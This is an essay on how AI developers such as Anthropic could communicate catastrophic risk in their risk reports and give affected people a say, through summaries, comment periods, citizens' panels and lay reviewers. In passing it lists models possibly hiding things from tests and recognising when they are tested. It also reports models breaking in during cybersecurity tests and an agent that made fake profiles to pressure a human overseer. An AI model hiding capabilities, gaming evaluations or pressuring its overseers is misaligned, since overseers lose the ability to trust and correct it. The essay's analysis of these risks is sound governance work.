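Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020, in five experiments with 5,780 people. When a figure came with a numerical range, people trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. Vague statements that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. The topics included unemployment and migration, so people might react differently to a possible catastrophe, but the results are a reason to describe uncertainty specifically rather than in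 a general disclaimer.

The August report already has a section on the limitations of its misalignment argument, with four headings. One is "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Anthropic could express all four in fewer than fifty words:

- Our models may be better at hiding things than our tests show.
- A larger model may suddenly behave differently.
- Models may know more often than we think that we are testing them.
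- They may do more harm than we expect in rare situations that are hard to find.

### What belongs at the top

A report could have one page for everyone, a few pages on each risk, and the full argument for specialists. But people may stop at the first page, as with layered privacy policies.

The first page therefore has to include the most important bad news. In the August report, the account of the missing filters is in section 4.5.8.2.2, five levels down. Developers could prevent this with a rule that the first page must list every failure that changed a rating or left a safeguard off for more than a few days, with a link to the full account.

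### The missing filters in about 120 words

Here is how an independent writer might explain the failure to a general reader:

> From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon were not running on its contractors' conversations. About 50,000 people had access to the AI without these filters. If it had helped one of them build such a weapon, many people could have died. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the danger, but says there may be similar gaps it has not found. Anthropic had an AI check every message, and it marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Staff read 92 of them and found no clear misuse. Anthropic raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Readers can send questions to Anthropic's safety contact, and complaints about false safety claims to California's Attorney General.

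This has a Flesch-Kincaid reading grade of about 10, compared with 18 for the scaling policy passage tested earlier. But shortening it also changed the impression it gives.

Some of the cuts make Anthropic look better. The rewrite leaves out that the same setting had turned off the logging, that many vendors could not screen out dangerous people, and that staff found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses. "No clear misuse" is accurate, but a reader who knew about those conversations would be less reassured.

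Another cut makes Anthropic look worse, because reading 92 of 1,197 conversations sounds careless without the explanation that most of the others came from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read every conversation that came from neither those teams nor deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Explaining this would take about thirty more words, and the writer would have to cut something else.

Most readers also can't use the rewrite to protect themselves, because the gap has closed and they could never have avoided it. It is more useful to a contractor who remembers an alarming conversation, or to a voter who wants to know whether voluntary safeguards are reliable. A writer could prepare a version for each, with different contacts at the end.

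### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the legal scholar Ben-Shahar (2014) argues that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". He and Carl Schneider surveyed its use in consumer protection, lending, medical consent and other fields. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they conclude that it fails to inform people or improve their decisions, and that it often harms the people it is supposed to help. They attribute the failure to the politics that produce the requirements, the incentives of the companies that must comply, and ordinary people's limited ability to use what they receive.

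If they are right, better writing will not do much. Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested that in 2016. They simplified privacy notices using recommended techniques and had more than 1,000 people read them. The simpler notices had little or no effect on what people understood or how much personal information they were willing to share.

In a series in The Regulatory Review, one scholar wrote that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Another contributor to the publication pointed to studies of successful policies. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their book, argues that the best design for disclosure is still an open question.

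The experiments support Bubb's position. The drug facts box helped people compare two options when a researcher asked them to, while simpler privacy notices did not help people who mainly wanted to do something else. A summary of a risk report is more likely to help someone who already has a question about AI, such as a reporter, an official or a worried contractor, than someone who comes across it by chance.

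A more serious objection is that disclosure can replace stronger protection. A third contributor to The Regulatory Review called disclosure "a fig leaf" for the failure to regulate markets effectively. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, also want policymakers to consider which problems need a meaningful regulatory response and what would help. Those are good reasons not to count a readable risk report as a safeguard, but weaker reasons not to write one, since a one-page summary takes very little work compared with a 186-page report.

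Prominent disclosure could also make companies less candid. When American legislators considered making hospitals report errors publicly, doctors argued that physicians would hide their mistakes to avoid liability, according to *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*. Anthropic might likewise have described the missing filters less fully if it had known the description would appear on the first page. Requiring every developer to answer the same questions would reduce that problem, because an honest company would no longer be the only one disclosing its failures.

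### Who should write the summary

A company that writes its own summary will be tempted to make itself look good. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei promises "an honest accounting" and then describes how Claude has helped with drug design, an Ebola outbreak and clinics in Burkina Faso. That focus is reasonable in a report on public benefits, but a risk summary with the same focus would be publicity.

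Exaggeration in a summary can also spread to news coverage. In a 2014 study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 health press releases from leading British universities with the research behind them and the news stories that followed. Forty per cent of the releases contained more direct advice than the research did. When a release contained exaggerated advice, so did 58 per cent of the news stories, compared with 17 per cent when it did not. The study doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but reporters on deadline often rely on press releases.

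Rules on style could help a little. European guidance on trial summaries, for example, tells sponsors to leave out promotional content. But a company can still mislead people by choosing which facts to include, so somebody independent needs to compare the summary with the full report.

METR has the necessary knowledge and access, but its strength is judging technical arguments. The terms of its October review also barred Jurkovic and colleagues from publishing without Anthropic's consent. Consumer groups and trade unions know better what their members would ask but lack access to the unredacted report. An AI model could draft a summary in seconds, but someone would have to check it closely, because the AI-generated summary on the OECD page gave the wrong reason for Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2.

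It would probably be best for an outside writer to write the summary from the unredacted report, with a technical reviewer to check the facts. Anthropic could correct errors and ask the writer to remove dangerous details, but it could not veto the summary. If it disagreed with the writer's emphasis, it could publish a reply. All large developers could pay into a common fund so that no company chose or paid its own writer.

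The writer should also test the summary before publication. Twenty people from outside the industry could read it and answer five questions: what happened, who could be harmed, how sure the company is, who has checked, and whom to ask. If only eight can explain how sure the company is, the writer should rewrite that part and test it on a new group. Twenty readers are too few to measure understanding precisely, but enough to reveal a sentence that most people misread.

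## How affected people could be given a say

People can understand a summary of a risk and still object to a company taking that risk. Experts who can test a model should estimate how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe. But whether that likelihood is acceptable also depends on value judgments that technical expertise can't settle, such as how much weight to give an unlikely disaster and whether some people should bear a risk so that others can benefit.

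### Who decides now

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judges both how large the risk is and whether the benefits justify it. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk rating and the "risk-benefit determination". Anthropic chooses outside reviewers for their experience in testing dangerous capabilities, and the policy does not specifically call for them to judge whether the benefits justify the risk.

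In its February report, Anthropic spent about four pages on the benefits of staying at the frontier and two sentences on its conclusion. It said it could promote good uses of AI, make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and inform governments and the public. One example was a discount of 70 to 75 per cent for nonprofits. It also wrote that it wasn't obvious whether speeding up AI development was good or bad for the world overall. That question may well matter more than any of the benefits it listed, but Anthropic treated it as a caveat.

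The August report reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic acknowledged the balance could shift as its models improve, according to Benzinga. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the benefits Anthropic claims, which include delaying the wide release of Mythos Preview and supporting some safety laws. But he points out that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether its own work passes the test.

People who agree on how large a risk is can still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, has published two limits that illustrate this. A hazardous plant should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and an accident that kills 50 or more people should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in a year.

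Take the top of Anthropic's range for a catastrophe from new biological weapons, 1 in 50 per decade, which is about 1 in 500 a year. Suppose such a weapon would kill ten million of the world's 8.3 billion people. Each person's average risk of death is then

1/500 × 10 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 1 in 415,000 a year

That is far below the first limit. But a yearly chance of 1 in 500 is ten times the second limit, for an event that would kill 200,000 times as many people. The comparison is rough, because the British limits are for industrial sites and Anthropic's range may include danger that would exist without AI. Somebody still has to decide which limit matters more, and that can't be determined by testing a model.

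### Four ways to take part

The table sets out four possible arrangements. None of them is in Anthropic's policy.

| Option | Who takes part | What they see | What they decide | What the company must do in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment period | Anyone | The draft policy, with every change marked | Nothing; they advise | Answer the main objections before the change takes effect |
| Right to an answer | Anyone may ask; an independent editor selects | The public risk report | Which questions the company must face | Answer in the next report, or explain why it can't |
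| Citizens' panel | About 100 people drawn by lottery | A checked summary, and experts who disagree with one another | What limit and conditions to recommend | Accept them or publish its reasons for refusing, by a fixed date |
| Lay reviewers | At least two non-specialists on each review | The unredacted report, in confidence | Whether to endorse the review or dissent | Publish their statement, minus any dangerous details |

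### Comments before a policy changes

Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version of its scaling policy until the day it takes effect, and the policy doesn't require it to consult the public first. On its Transparency Hub, a website about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) welcomes feedback from "the AI community and policymakers", but most of the people who bear the risk belong to neither group.

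American federal agencies have had stricter duties since 1946. They must publish most proposed rules, accept comments from anyone and explain the final rule, and a court can strike a rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. A developer could copy all of this except the court review. If Anthropic had followed this process for its new weapons threshold, someone could have objected to the draft because a model would now have to do more to reach the threshold, and the company would have had to respond before making the change.

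Comments can improve a policy even without such a duty. In April, readers' questions led Anthropic to clarify its threshold for automated research. But the people who comment are rarely typical of the public. In a 2006 study of comments on 40 federal rules, Jason and Susan Yackee found that businesses had sent more than half of the comments and that agencies tended to move towards what businesses wanted.

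A comment period would also slow Anthropic down. Twice in the spring of 2026, Anthropic replaced a version of the policy after only 27 days, so a 30-day comment period on that version would still have been open when the next one came out. To limit the delay, the company could group minor changes together and let any change that strengthens a safeguard take effect immediately.

### A right to an answer

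Even elected politicians have struggled to get full answers from Anthropic. In August 2026, members of the US Congress wrote to the company about its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, also raised a case from the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Mythos 5 created fake online profiles to pressure a person overseeing a software project.

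After Anthropic replied, the members sent a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, calling its unwillingness to provide the information they had requested "deeply concerning". They asked whether, and by what date, it would publish a full timeline, the results of its experiments and METR's complete findings. Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents included some of this information, but the letters alone did not oblige it to publish anything.

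A right to an answer would work better with a fixed procedure. Anyone could submit a question after a risk report came out. An editor the company did not choose would merge duplicates and pick perhaps ten, favoring questions that many people had asked or that could change a rating. Most people would wait no more than about six months for a reply. If the company refused to answer a question, it would have to say whether the reason was security, privacy or commercial secrecy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could check whether that reason was genuine.

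This would let readers spot evasion by comparing each question with its answer, but it would not let the public decide anything about a model.

### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel, or assembly, brings together people selected by lottery, gives them time to question experts, and asks them for recommendations. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that such panels are very well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept. Such judgments rarely require diagnosing an urgent technical fault, so the panels can work slowly.

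One of the closest precedents is a 1976 dispute over genetics research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and some residents feared that dangerous organisms would escape. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of hearings with scientists on both sides, the panel recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with more safeguards than the federal government required. The council made those safeguards law the following month.

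The Cambridge panel changed the outcome because the council had legal power over the laboratories and had paused the work while the panel deliberated. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate was in a weaker position. It brought together 150 people for seven weekends in 2019 and 2020 and cost about €5.4 million. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149, and the government weakened others. At their last session, members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

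Recent exercises on AI have been smaller. In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, at the federal technology institute in Lausanne, surveyed people in French-speaking Switzerland and then ran a citizens' assembly over four full days. It made the group as diverse and representative as possible and sent the assembly's proposals to political authorities, who had no duty to adopt them. In spring 2026, 99 people met in Edinburgh for one day, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. They were stakeholders, meaning people with an existing interest in the subject, and their recommendations included a citizens' assembly.

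People also raise risks that a developer has left out. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) lists what one group agreed on after five weeks of study. Its first recommendation is about data centres' use of water and energy, which is not among the main threats in Anthropic's risk reports. The inquiry came from a campaigning organisation, so its priorities may not be the public's. But a panel that could discuss only Anthropic's list of threats would be unable to consider whether other risks matter too.

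For a risk report, organisers could give a panel Anthropic's range for the risk from biological weapons. They could then ask what the company should have to do before releasing a more capable model if the true figure were 1 in 50 per decade, and what it should do if nobody could narrow the range. The panel would not need to work out the figure itself.

### What developers have tried

Developers have asked the public for advice several times, mostly about how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, which overlapped by about half with those it had written itself. The next year it added one principle from the exercise,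 on respect for disabled people, to the constitution of its commercial models.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways to set rules for AI. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should behave, then adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and declined others.

Participants in both companies' exercises changed a few rules, which is more than many consultations achieve. But neither company asked them whether it should train or release a more powerful model. Anthropic also ran a larger survey that had even less to do with risk. It asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work. A survey of users also leaves out people who have never used Claude, even though they could die in an attack planned with its help.

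### Neighbours of dangerous sites

Some older industries have given the people they affect a permanent role. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, local communities, fishing groups and Alaska Native organisations formed the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council. The company that runs the oil terminal agreed to fund it for as long as oil flows through the pipeline, initially with $2 million a year. The contract protects the council's independence and gives it the same access to the terminal as government regulators have. If the operators reject a recommendation, federal law requires them to explain why in writing.

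The council employs its own staff and commissions its own research, but it can't stop a tanker from sailing. It pressed for stronger tugs to escort tankers and for equipment to capture harmful vapours during loading, and the operators eventually introduced both. Federal rules were tightening over the same period, so it is hard to say how much the council contributed to these changes.

France requires a local information commission at every major nuclear site. Local politicians, environmental groups, trade unions and experts sit on it, and it can pay for independent studies. The commission at Fessenheim, near the German border, brought in outside scientists to examine the reactors' ten-yearly inspections. The national government, not the commission, decided to close the plant in 2020.

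An AI developer could copy the Alaskan contract by guaranteeing a council's funding for several years, giving it access to staff and records, and promising written replies. Choosing the council's members would be harder, because the people at risk from an AI model may live anywhere, whereas people near an oil terminal know they live near it and already have local organisations. Groups with members in many places, such as nurses' unions, disability organisations and consumer associations, could nominate some of the members, and a lottery could fill the remaining seats.

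### Lay members on review bodies

Ethics committees for medical research already combine specialists and outsiders. In the United States, each committee must have at least one member who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. These members vote on whether a study can go ahead, although a majority can outvote them. Research has found that some feel intimidated by the experts on the committee.

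Lay members would fit naturally into the external review of a risk report. They could read the unredacted text, ask the specialists to explain it, and write a separate opinion on whether the company had justified imposing the risk. Appointing two or three would let them support one another. Anthropic would have to amend its policy, which requires reviewers to have significant experience of evaluating dangerous capabilities. Its rules on conflicts of interest could apply to lay members unchanged.

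### Objections

The need for secrecy is an obstacle to using lay reviewers, who might leak dangerous details or commercial secrets. But many Anthropic employees already read the unredacted reports, and a few more readers under the same duty of confidentiality would add little risk. A citizens' panel needs far less access, because it can debate how to respond to a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe without learning how to build a weapon that could cause one.

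A stronger objection is that panels are slow. The Cambridge panel took about five months, and Anthropic may release several models in that time, so a panel can't approve each release. It could set a limit in advance and meet again every year, or sooner if a risk rating rose. The November pause that Eadicicco reported also shows that developers can sometimes make time when they think safety requires it.

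Critics may also doubt that the participants represent the public. Climate Assembly UK, which six parliamentary committees commissioned and which met in 2020, sent invitations to 30,000 households. Fewer than 6 per cent volunteered, and people willing to give up several weekends may differ from those who refuse. To correct for this, the organisers chose members who matched the population on age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and how worried they were about climate change. An AI panel could match people on their worry about AI in the same way. The assembly cost about £520,000, which a company of Anthropic's size could easily afford.

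Open invitations are worse at representing the public. The British petition *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament. It needed 10,000 to get a government response. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking. Neither number measures what most people think, because the first depends on who heard about the petition and the second on whom the organisers could recruit.

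Representing people in other countries is harder. A Swiss panel cannot speak for Kenyans, who might suffer just as much in a pandemic. But a worldwide panel is feasible. In 2021 organisers of the Global Assembly on climate chose 100 people from 49 countries by lottery, and Meta has held online discussions about virtual reality with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. One person cannot represent a whole country, but a worldwide panel would at least include people whom an American company's regulators have no duty to consider.

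The most damaging objection to consultation is that a company could use it to deflect criticism. It could choose a harmless question, publicise the answers it liked and tell critics that the public had been heard. Asking 81,000 people what they want from AI, for example, produces warm quotations but doesn't oblige the company to do anything. The best protection is for someone outside the company to set the question, select the participants and publish the results, and for the company to be required to reply by a set date. If a developer won't accept those terms, an honest survey that doesn't claim democratic approval would be better than a panel.

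### Why elected governments should set the limit

A company can ignore even a perfectly run panel, and its competitors never agreed to the panel. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) goes further, arguing that nobody voted for the race to build machines that replace people, and that people would reject it if they had the chance. That prediction is hard to test because voters have never faced the question in that form, but the objection that nobody voted for the race does not depend on it.

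Amodei also says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. He writes in his November essay that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and "the societies that govern it". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a call for guardrails. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Amodei wants the US government to be able to temporarily halt the most advanced AI development.

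An elected government has a better claim to set the limit than a company's executives do. It can bind every developer in its territory and pay for its own experts, and voters can remove it if they dislike the result. It can also be slow, listen too closely to the industry and neglect foreigners. Those faults don't give executives the better claim, but they are reasons for governments to consult panels and cooperate with one another.

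A regulator with the power to halt development would also have to decide when to use it. In a June proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommends California's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of serious harm. The definition specifies the kind of harm but not what probability of it is too high.

Britain faced the same gap with nuclear power. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public could discuss them. The Health and Safety Executive did so in 1988 and issued a revised version in 1992, including the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

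Ireland has connected a citizens' panel to a binding decision. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on most abortions. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. Legislators could similarly ask a panel to recommend a limit on AI risk. They would then debate the recommendation in public and vote on it themselves.

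Affected people would still have to decide what happens when nobody can calculate the risk, as with misalignment. A legislature could let developers continue until someone shows that a model is too dangerous, or make them stop until they show that it is safe enough. Experts can explain how often each rule would go wrong and in which direction, but the people who would live with those errors should choose between them.
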